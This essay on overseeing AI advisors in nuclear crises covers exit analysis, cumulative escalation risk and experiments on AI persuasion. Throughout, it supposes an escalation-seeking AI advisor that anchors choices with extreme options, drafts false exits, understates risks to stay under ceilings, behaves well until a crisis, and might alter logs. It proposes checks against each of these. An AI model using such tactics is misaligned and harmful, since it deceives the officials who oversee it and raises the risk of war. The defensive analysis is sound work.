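An exit analysis can protect a government only if what leaders read affects what they choose. The best evidence comes from survey experiments on nuclear strikes. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a news story about a war with Iran. In the story, which is printed in the paper's supplement, Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier and American troops are fighting their way inland. The president can continue the ground war, which the United States will eventually win, or end it by dropping a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad.

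Half the participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half that it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone read that the military had revised its plan and now offered both strikes. The results below exclude two groups who read that the strike would save only some of the troops, which leaves about 1,230 people in each row.

| Strike that participants saw first | Chose a strike at first | Chose either strike once both were listed |
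|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen the larger strike, 169 moved from the ground war to the smaller strike and only 23 moved from a strike to the ground war. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Some of the 169 may have been consistent, since a person can reject killing 2 million civilians and still accept killing 100,000. But that can't explain the last column, where both groups chose from the same three options and support for using a nuclear weapon still differed by almost 8 percentage points, depending on which strike they had seen first.

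An AI advisor could use this effect by proposing something extreme on day three and the deadline on day four. The reverse order had little effect in this experiment. Adding the 2-million strike to the list hardly raised total support among people who had started with the smaller one, although Kissinger had warned in 1968 against surrounding a favoured option with extreme ones. Some of them switched to the larger strike, and others went back to the ground war. Post, Slovic and McDermott described the overall finding as a decoy effect, in which a worse option makes another look better. The full paper rejected that label for the group that moved most, because those people had changed their views after a less terrible strike was added.

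Predicting future American losses also raised support for the 100,000-death strike, from 13.8 per cent when the story did not mention them to 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000.

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested how offering people a way out affects their decision to launch a nuclear strike. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), she showed some people only a list of strikes with different death tolls, and told others that they could also choose not to launch. More people declined to launch when given that option. Most of the difference came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that they had wanted a way out but had not thought to ask for one.

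There are no published figures for the size of this effect. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, still listed the study as an unpublished manuscript. Part of the effect may also come from the study's design, if participants who saw only strikes had no way to refuse them all. Even so, the advice is easy to follow. Weiner wants advisers to present "do not launch" as prominently as any strike. Slovic and his coauthors would put it on the same page and in the same format as the strikes, next to options for pausing to verify and for signalling restraint.

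These experiments are only indirect evidence for exit analysis. The participants were members of the public who answered alone and chose among actions for their own country. None of them read about what a rival's leaders could do. The results make it plausible that ministers will neglect an option such as neutral inspection if nobody has written it down. They don't show that ministers who read about State B's exits will choose a milder step, and some ministers might use the analysis to find escape routes to block. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials the same proposed deadline, with and without an exit analysis, and comparing how many approve, amend or reject it.

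### When closing exits works

Supporters of commitment tactics have a serious objection to this. These tactics work by removing ways to back down, so a cabinet that insists on preserving those options may make its threats too weak to work.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied an extreme version of this idea, a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out. A partial precedent is Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was defensive and left the launch to a person, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a fully automatic system could help an aggressor.

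In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that Putin had ordered his military to carry out this threat, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that the threat was real.

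| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, with milder wording | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 British members of Parliament | No; about 39% either way | Yes; support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

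In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that governments might be tempted to build such systems. They summarize the three experiments as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Not every experiment found both effects, but each found at least one, so the objection has some support.

The results fit Schelling's theory better than they fit the case for leaving a rival no way to back down. Putin had removed his own freedom to back down, but NATO could still comply easily by holding back its missiles and aircraft. State B, by contrast, would have to do something humiliating in public. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggested that the members of Parliament may have found it easier to justify backing down when they could blame an unprecedented machine. If so, the automated threat worked partly because it gave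 the other side an excuse to back down.

An automatic response can raise the chance of war even if it reduces defiance. Suppose that State B would defy an ordinary threat half the time, and that State A's leaders would then carry it out in 30 per cent of cases. The chance of war is 15 per cent. Now suppose that an automatic response reduces defiance by 9 points, as in the parliamentary sample, but always strikes when State B defies the threat. The chance of war rises to 41 per cent. In every 100 such crises, State A would get its way 9 more times and go to war 26 more times. To keep the chance of war at 15 per cent, the automatic response would have to reduce defiance by 35 points, almost four times the reduction Schwartz and Horowitz found. Survey answers are a rough guide to what a government would do, but the gap between 9 and 35 points is large.

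That calculation leaves out false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was mistaken and did not report an attack to his superiors. If the response had been automatic, no one would have been there to make that judgment. The first British sample thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely under automation, but the members of Parliament saw no difference. Leaders may therefore be less worried about accidents than their voters.

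Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advised against building these systems. They also cited work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. A government can take the objection seriously and still do exit analysis. It can make a firm threat and give up some of its own freedom to act, as long as it has first made sure that the rival has a way to back down.

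### False exits

If the cabinet requires a section on how State B can back down, an AI advisor that steers toward confrontation can fill it with exits that State B could never accept. For example, it could propose neutral inspection but add conditions that each sound sensible and together make the inspection unacceptable to State B.

| Condition | The case for it | Why State B would refuse |
|---|---|---|
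| The inspectors come from State A's closest ally | They are experienced and available | Its public would see no difference from State A's navy |
| Inspections begin within 12 hours | State B could hide the cargo | Orders take a day to reach every captain |
| State B first admits that it misled State A | Trust requires honesty | The admission would cost its leaders more than the inspection |
| The inspectors also visit State B's naval base | The cargo was loaded there | It would expose secrets that have nothing to do with the island |

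Governments have written false exits without help from AI. On 23 July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands. Its leaders wanted war and expected Serbia to refuse. Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an inquiry on its soil. Austria-Hungary declared war five days after delivering the demands.

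Offering the rival a false way to back down can do more harm than offering none, because it lets a cabinet believe it has been generous. When State B rejects the offer, the ministers will feel more justified in taking the next step. People look for that kind of justification. In the experiment by Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, about 65 per cent of those who supported a nuclear strike considered their choice virtuous, nearly the same share as among those who chose the ground war. The paper recommended that every list given to a leader include "genuine" non-nuclear options, but did not specify who should decide what counts as genuine.

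Neither the AI advisor nor the minister who wants the step should judge whether State B can back down. A second AI system that reads the same brief would also be a weak check. State A needs two or three people who know State B's politics from their own work and who report to the official running the debate among advisers. The former ambassador and the domestic specialist from the red team would be good choices. They should list the ways State B could back down before they see the advisor's list. The advisor can then add to theirs, since an extra suggestion does little harm if somebody checks it.

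These specialists can test an exit by drafting what State B's president would say in public after taking it, much as Thompson did for Khrushchev. They can also remove any conditions that State A does not need. For example, State A could drop a demand that inspectors come from an allied country, because inspectors from a neutral one would find missiles as easily.

The strongest test is to ask State B. State A's foreign minister could tell the diplomat that neutral inspection is acceptable in principle and ask which countries State B would trust. A serious answer shows that State B has a way to back down and that its government knows it. But asking reveals that State A is willing to settle, and State B may stall while another ship unloads. State A can limit the stalling by asking for a reply within a day. This would also be a deadline, but because it is private, State B could meet it without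 appearing to give in.

Sometimes no exit will pass the check, because the rival may want a war or its leaders may be unable to survive any retreat. The specialists should then write "none" instead of offering a weak exit, and the cabinet should treat the step as a decision to fight unless State A backs down. Exits can also close between meetings as ships sail, newspapers publish and generals make speeches, so the specialists have to repeat the check before every step, even those that look too small to need it.

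## Adding up the risk of a sequence of steps

An exit analysis covers one step at a time. Even if every step leaves State B a way to retreat, each can add a small chance that a collision, a misread signal or an angry decision starts a war before State B retreats. State A's cabinet therefore also needs an estimate of the risk of the whole sequence.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that war comes after step *i* and before the next step, given that it has not come already. State A gets through the first step without war with chance 1 − *p*₁, and through the first two with chance (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). The chance of war at some point in *n* steps is the remainder:

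1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each *p*ᵢ takes account of everything that came before it. Each *p*ᵢ must also include the danger from State B's reply. If each of State A's eight steps and each of State B's eight replies carries a 3 per cent risk, the total risk is 39 per cent, but a staff that counts only its own steps will report 22 per cent.

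### State A's eight steps

The table applies the formula to two invented sets of figures. In Case 1, every step has a 3 per cent chance of war. In Case 2, the public warning has a 1 per cent chance, and each later step is 1.5 times as risky as the one before, because the ships are closer together and both governments have less time to think.

| Step | Case 1: total so far | Case 2: chance at this step | Case 2: total so far |
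|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Naval patrols | 5.9% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Higher alert | 8.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Inspections | 11.5% | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| Public deadline | 14.1% | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| Advance authority to fire on ships | 16.7% | 7.6% | 19.2% |
| Announced automatic response | 19.2% | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| Visible strike preparations | 21.6% | 17.1% | 40.6% |

Over the whole sequence, the chance of war is about 22 per cent in Case 1 and 41 per cent in Case 2, even though Case 2 starts with the safer step. Adding up the chances for each step gives 24 and 49 per cent. This overstates the total, but when the chances are small it is close enough for a staff officer who needs a quick estimate.

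A limit on the risk of each step would do little to reduce this danger. If the cabinet refused any step with more than a 5 per cent chance of war, it would still approve all eight steps in Case 1 and the first four in Case 2. A 5 per cent ceiling on the total risk would stop Case 1 at the second step, the naval patrols, and Case 2 at the fourth, the inspections. A ceiling on the total is also harder to evade. An advisor can split a 3 per cent step into three 1 per cent steps that each look trivial, but together they still carry a risk of about 3 per cent.

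Where a government should set the ceiling on total risk depends on how much the dispute is worth, which can't be settled by mathematics. Ministers can judge this more calmly before the first ship sails.

### Competitions in risk-taking

These steps work partly by being dangerous. A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still do something that might start one by accident, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the one who cares less about the quarrel should give in first. On this account, the two sides in a nuclear crisis compete by taking risks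 that they share.

If Schelling was right, a naval patrol puts pressure on State B partly because it could go wrong, so a cabinet that wants pressure has to accept some risk. An advisor that seeks escalation wants the risk that an honest hardliner would regret. Each time State B fails to give way, the advisor can use Schelling's theory to make a respectable argument that State A must show it will bear a little more danger.

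This argument is hard to resist if the cabinet judges each step alone. Suppose that winning the dispute is worth 10 to State A and a war would cost it 100. The advisor claims that the next step has a 40 per cent chance of making State B give way, for an expected gain of 4, and a 3 per cent chance of causing war, for an expected loss of 3. The expected gain is larger, so the cabinet approves. If State B stands firm each time and the cabinet approves eight such steps on the same forecast, it will have accepted a total expected loss of 22 to win something worth 10. If the 40 per cent figure were accurate, four steps in a row would fail only 13 per cent of the time, so the cabinet should have begun to doubt the forecasts after the fourth failure.

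Pauly and McDermott criticise Schelling for leaving people out. An accident starts a nuclear war only if somebody decides to respond to it, and that decision depends on the leader's emotions, biases and self-control, and on whether subordinates obey. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes such a decision from October 1962. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, they would attack the site that fired it. Four days later one did, killing the pilot, but Kennedy held back. Another president might have kept to the plan. The probability of a step therefore depends on the particular leaders on both sides, and it can change overnight if one of them feels humiliated.

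### How people judge repeated risks

Few people can work out in their heads how a repeated risk adds up. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, give the example of a drug with a 5 per cent chance of a harmful side effect each year. Over five years, the chance of suffering it at least once is between 22 and 23 per cent. In earlier research on problems of this kind, only one or two people in 100 got the right answer.

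People both underestimate and overestimate cumulative risk. In experiments Doyle published in 1997, 16 per cent of participants did not realise that the chance of a house suffering at least one natural disaster rises with the number of years. Many others multiplied the yearly chance by the number of years, which gives too high a figure, and some arrived at answers above 100 per cent. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked about floods and found two distinct groups, one that severely underestimated the cumulative risk and one that moderately overestimated it. The underestimators also made riskier choices about insurance. A cabinet could easily contain both kinds of people, who would disagree about a plan without noticing that they had calculated its cumulative risk differently.

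Splitting a risk into small parts can make it look smaller. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told people they had a 58 per cent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants read that one kind of flea caused all the cases, and others read a list of seven kinds, each with its own small percentage. The second group judged infection less likely on average. Most of that group still answered close to 58 per cent, but a minority gave very low figures, and some of them had averaged the seven percentages instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58 per cent when explaining their answers did not show the effect. The fleas were alternative causes of one infection rather than steps in a sequence, but a minister who reads eight small percentages with no total could make the same mistake.

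Living through a risk can also make it seem smaller. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling its results. When the rare outcome had a chance of 5 per cent or less, those who learned from experience made choices that gave it too little weight more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that something similar explains the calm in South Korea, where people had lived through 147 North Korean missile tests by March 2020. Near misses can have the same effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that when luck prevents a disaster, managers treat the event as a success and then feel safer. If a State A patrol ship misses an escort by 50 metres, the cabinet may conclude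 that its captains can handle close encounters.

These were mostly experiments with gambles, floods and illnesses, and none tested a cabinet in a nuclear crisis. But they suggest a simple remedy, which is to calculate the cumulative risk for people. De La Maza and colleagues found that stating it improved both judgements and choices. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* makes the same case for aviation, where staff could see the chance that a route will meet dangerous weather at least once, instead of having to calculate it. The figure alone may not convince people, however. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) reports that people tend to find accumulated risks implausible and to distrust the data behind them.

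McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people, mostly undergraduates, three problems about repeated risks. Participants whose questions followed only the people still unharmed after each round got an average of 22.0 out of 24 answers right, while those whose questions kept referring to the whole original group averaged 15.4. State A's staff could use the first method by asking ministers to imagine 1,000 crises like this one. With a 3 per cent risk of war at each step, 970 would still be at peace after the public warning and 941 after the patrols. After the strike preparations, 784 would still be at peace and 216 would have ended in war.

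War also ends the sequence, as death does in Russian roulette, and specialists can miscalculate this kind of risk too. McCloy and colleagues put the chance of death from three shots of a revolver with bullets in two of its six chambers at 7 in 15, or 47 per cent, because 7 of the 15 possible sequences end in death. But those sequences are not equally likely. If the player spins the cylinder before each shot, the chance of death is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 per cent. A staff would make the same error if it counted the ways a crisis could unfold without weighting them by probability.

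### Risk already survived

A decision theorist could object to keeping a running total at all. By day four, State A has taken four steps, which in Case 1 carried a combined 11.5 per cent chance of war. No war came, and nothing the cabinet does now can change the risk it has already taken. Two governments with the same position and the same options should make the same choice, even if one took more risk to get there. A cabinet that refuses a good step because it has "used up" its 5 per cent is like an investor who decides whether to sell a share by looking at what it cost.

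The objection is right about past risk, so the review has to count only the risk still ahead. On day one that includes every step, and the cabinet should ask for the full total before it approves the public warning. On day four it should leave out the completed steps and add up the risk of those still planned. The four remaining steps carry an 11.5 per cent chance of war in Case 1 and a 36 per cent chance in Case 2. The Case 2 figure is nearly as high as it was for the whole sequence on day one, because the most dangerous steps come last.

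When reviewers assess the next step, they should include the danger that remains from earlier ones. State A's patrols are still at sea and its crews are on alert. Reviewers should estimate the deadline's risk with those ships in place, and again on the assumption that they pull back first. If the risk is 5 per cent with the patrols and 2 per cent without them, the cabinet has found a safer version of the step, which it would have missed if it had treated the patrols as settled.

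Four steps without war are only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, though some ministers will argue that they prove it. A cabinet might believe that every step carries the same risk of war, and that this risk is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. After four steps without war, it should lower the probability that the 5 per cent figure is correct from 50 to 46 per cent. Its estimate of the risk from the next step then falls only from 3 to 2.8 per cent.

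A cabinet that looks forward can also go wrong if it considers only the next step. Each morning it would disregard the risks already taken, find a new risk of 3 per cent and approve it. The running total helps by triggering a wider review. When it passes the ceiling, the cabinet has to stop and review everything still planned, then decide on the basis of future risk alone.

### The risk of waiting

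Waiting also carries risk. If State A keeps its patrols in place and does nothing else, a 1 per cent daily chance of war adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten days. If the daily chance starts at 1 per cent and grows by half each day, the total reaches 41 per cent on the eighth day, the same as for Case 2's eight steps. An advisor biased toward escalation will readily point this out, and may compare the total risk of a long wait with the risk of only the next step. Ministers should insist on comparing complete plans over the same period.

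State A's leader has postponed the deadline by a day, partly to ask the diplomat about neutral inspection. Say that the delay carries a 1 per cent chance of war and that there is a 40 per cent chance that neutral inspection ends the crisis. If it doesn't, State A goes ahead with the four remaining steps from Case 2, which it has a 64.5 per cent chance of getting through without war. The total risk is

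1 − 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.645) = 22 per cent,

compared with 36 per cent for going ahead at once. The delay would reduce the risk of war even if the chance of a settlement were only 2 per cent.

Delay is harder to justify if State B can use the time. If State B landed weapons that raised the risk of the remaining steps from 36 to 60 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of a settlement was above about 42 per cent. General Taylor made a similar argument in 1962, when he warned that the Soviets would soon hide their missiles. The calculation also covers only the risk of war, so the cabinet has to weigh separately what it would lose if another cargo reached the island.

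Sometimes every available plan will exceed the ceiling. The ceiling can then force a review, but the cabinet still has to choose the least dangerous plan it can accept.

### Where the figures come from

Nobody can measure the probabilities in these sums. Hellman collected estimates of the danger in October 1962 from people who had managed the crisis. Treasury Secretary Dillon said there had been no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Bundy put that risk at 1 in 100. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy's figure is second-hand and refers to war in general, not specifically a nuclear exchange, but that explains only part of the gap. Spread over eight equal steps, Bundy's estimate comes to about 0.13 per cent a step and Kennedy's to between 5 and 8 per cent. Hellman also noted that such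 estimates need revising, because Americans learned only decades later about the nuclear weapons that Soviet submarines and troops had with them.

Hellman tries to do better by studying near misses, as engineers do. Before July 2000, no Concorde had crashed. That month a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane came down. The first two stages had been happening for years. Concorde's tyres failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst who multiplied the chances of each stage could have seen the danger before anybody died. In the same way, State A's staff could count how often the two navies have come close to colliding and how often a close call has led to shots.

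The later stages are much harder to estimate for a war than for an aircraft. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 per cent that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. In 1999 a British general refused an American general's order that risked combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo. Hellman puts the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order at 50 per cent, again because one of the two officers had favoured it. Hellman presents these as rough starting points, and they are little more than guesses. The method is mainly useful for showing where a sequence could go wrong.

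Hellman's best-known estimate, that the chance of a major nuclear war is about 1 per cent a year, has a similar weakness. He argues that 10 per cent is too high, because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and that 0.1 per cent is too low, because it would mean about 1,000 years before a catastrophe became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, there would be 15 crises like the one over Cuba in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. But if Bundy's 1 in 100 was right, the chance that any of the 15 crises would end in nuclear war is only 14 per cent, and the lower limit would no longer hold. Hellman's own 2008 estimate of the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use ran from 1 to 50 per cent. The yearly average also doesn't show the risk in a particular week, since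 he thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried over a tenth of all the risk in those 66 years.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) called these risks inherently difficult to assess and communicate. It also explained that false precision is tempting because people often trust an exact figure more than an honest range. An advisor that reports a risk of "2.7 per cent" may therefore seem more reliable than a diplomat who says "somewhere between 1 and 10". A 1 per cent chance also feels safer than a chance of 1 in 100, because "1 in 100" makes people picture the one case. Different readers translate a word such as "unlikely" into very different numbers.

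If the AI advisor estimates the risk of each step, it controls the total. If it reported 0.5 per cent for each of State A's eight steps instead of 3 per cent, the total would fall from 22 per cent to under 4, below a 5 per cent ceiling. No one could prove any single estimate wrong. The cabinet would then be worse off than with no calculation, because it would believe that somebody had checked the cumulative risk.

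Rough figures can still settle some decisions. Eight equally risky steps exceed a 5 per cent ceiling on total risk if each carries a risk of more than about 0.64 per cent, or 1 in 156. Reviewers therefore only need to judge whether each step's risk is above that threshold, not whether it is 3 or 6 per cent. A former ambassador and a naval officer may agree on that even if they disagree about much else.

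### A usable risk record

The National Academies concluded that a risk analysis is most useful when its method and assumptions are clear, others can repeat it, people trust the process, and it addresses the decision at hand. For State A, that means a written record with several named sources. Each person estimates the danger before seeing the advisor's figures or anyone else's, and gives a reason others can check. The entries for the postponed deadline might look like this.

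| Source | War from the deadline | War over the four remaining steps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former ambassador | 8% | 40% | State B will send escorts and cannot be seen to turn back |
| Retired naval officer | 4% | 25% | Escorts will come, but experienced captains can avoid a collision |
| Defence ministry planners | 1% | 6% | State B will probably give way within 48 hours |
| AI advisor (logged but not counted) | 0.5% | 2% | State B is bluffing |

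The cabinet should see the range, 6 to 40 per cent, rather than an average. It should also see the range as a count, with between 60 and 400 of 1,000 such crises ending in war. Even the lowest human estimate here is above the ceiling. The reasons behind the estimates show what to investigate next, since the planners' figure depends on State B giving way and the red team has already predicted that it will not. Anger makes people more willing to take risks, so the staff should collect a first set of estimates for the whole path on day one, before any incident at sea.

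Certain events should pause the plan automatically:

- The middle estimate for the steps still planned passes the ceiling.
- Two sources differ by more than a factor of ten on the same step.
- Somebody proposes a step that was not in the plan on day one.
- The two sides have a near miss, such as a collision or a warning shot.
- Two steps in a row fail to have the effect that the advisor predicted.

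An advisor with information about a 5 per cent ceiling can tailor its advice to come in at 4.9 per cent, so most of these triggers are events that people can observe for themselves. During a pause, State A takes no further steps that add pressure, but its leader can still offer a concession. The pause needs a fixed length, perhaps six hours, because the ships already at sea remain a danger while ministers talk.

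The custodian's staff should keep the log on paper or on a computer with no connection to the advisor, and nobody should be able to change an entry after making it. If the advisor could edit the log, it could lower an old estimate or remove a failed forecast, and even with read-only access it could learn which arguments had worked on which minister. The first entry should state what the dispute is about and which steps the cabinet would refuse to take in response. The custodian should read that entry aloud before the cabinet votes on any of those steps.

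## Whether human reviewers can resist a steering advisor

A risk log and automatic pauses are useful only if somebody is willing to doubt the advice they are reading. In the spring of 2026, American officials caught a mistake in an AI-assisted intelligence report only just in time. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) recounted that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the military during the war with Iran and immediately caused alarm, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according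 to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

The officials had an advantage that State A's reviewers would lack. The report contained a false claim about a ship's cargo, and the model had no reason to defend that claim or try another. A steering advisor can keep to true statements and adapt when someone objects. To resist it, a reviewer has to notice that the advice leans toward escalation, identify the premises behind that lean, and stop or delay the recommended step.

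### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People sometimes follow bad advice from machines and sometimes reject good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

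People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a little more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. The rates combine good and bad advice, so they measure how easily people were swayed rather than how often they were misled.

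In a tabletop exercise for the US State Department, experts on nuclear command systems, AI and conflict discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, the report on the exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, called for more research on the size of this gap in confidence and left open whether greater familiarity with AI would close it. The report appeared in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and officials who now use AI every day may trust it more.

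People have died both when operators trusted an automated system too much and when they trusted it too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot missile system, which caused three deaths. An automated aid made errors, and operators habitually relied on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

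Experience, time and prior belief all affect which error a person makes. Experience matters partly because people check a machine less when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A steering advisor could therefore give excellent advice for months and try to steer decisions only in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that crisis data differ from peacetime data, so even an honest advisor's peacetime record may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a crisis.

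People rely more on AI advice when a task is difficult. In the aircraft experiment, they switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which had shorter time limits or hid more of the plane. Each additional correct answer during practice lowered the switching rate by about one percentage point, probably because people who knew they were good at the task trusted themselves more.

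The effect of prior belief is less clear. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this pattern among the 1,345 civil servants they tested shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, State A's reviewers might benefit from studying real failures such as the report on the Chinese ship, although the alertness may fade.

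### How far the results apply to officials

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |
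| Changed their answer when told the aid was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer when told the aid was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public and, unlike them, paid attention to whether the aid had been tested. Kahn and colleagues thought military education and training with AI might explain this but could not prove it. The public sample also dated from 2022 and the cadet sample from 2025, and people learned a lot about AI in between.

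They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is less reliable because the analysis seems to include every trial with AI advice, and to count people who had already given the right answer as having rejected the AI. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 702 people should produce about 1,560 such trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

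It is encouraging for State A that trained people can resist wrong advice when they are able to check it. In the rounds behind these error rates, participants could see the wing and tail, whereas a cabinet has no such picture of State B's intentions. The cadets were about 22 years old and had no career or policy to defend, so their results are a better guide to how junior analysts would behave than to how ministers would. Trusting a well-tested aid, as the cadets did, would not protect State A against an advisor that steers only in a real crisis.

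### Noticing the slant

A slant is hard to notice because people can be influenced without recognising it. In a 2025 trial by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI system, which in some cases had a hidden goal of steering them toward a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62 per cent of people who talked to a manipulative system moved toward harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those who talked to a neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42 and 13 per cent. Systems that also had a list of psychological tactics were no more effective than those with only the hidden goal.

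AI can also outperform people who are paid to persuade. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 1,242 Americans take a quiz while either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, argued for a particular answer. Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did, and raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for right ones. A cabinet that blocked all of an AI advisor's influence would also lose the benefit of its correct advice.

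In the largest of these experiments, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models worked by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Staff often treat a detailed brief as a sign of careful work, so a steering advisor would have good reason to write one. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that in nuclear strategy, a more sophisticated AI would make fewer routine errors but could mislead more convincingly.

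Labeling advice as AI-written offers little protection. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, which shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the message made no significant difference, even though nearly all of them believed the label. State A's ministers already know that their advisor is an AI, so a label on each page would add nothing. A warning that the advisor may be steering them toward a confrontation might work better.

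Knowing more about AI may help people resist a little. In another 2025 experiment, with about 300 Americans, Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that politically biased models moved decisions toward the model's side, even among people who supported the other party. Participants who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the link was weak.

These participants were members of the public who had little at stake and mostly talked to the AI for a few minutes. Officials know their subject better and have firmer views, which should make them harder to persuade. But they would deal with the same advisor for days, under pressure, on questions with no answer to look up. Nobody can convert a 10-point shift in opinions about domestic policy into the chance that a cabinet approves a deadline. The experiments do show that intelligent readers should not expect to notice when an AI is manipulating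 them.

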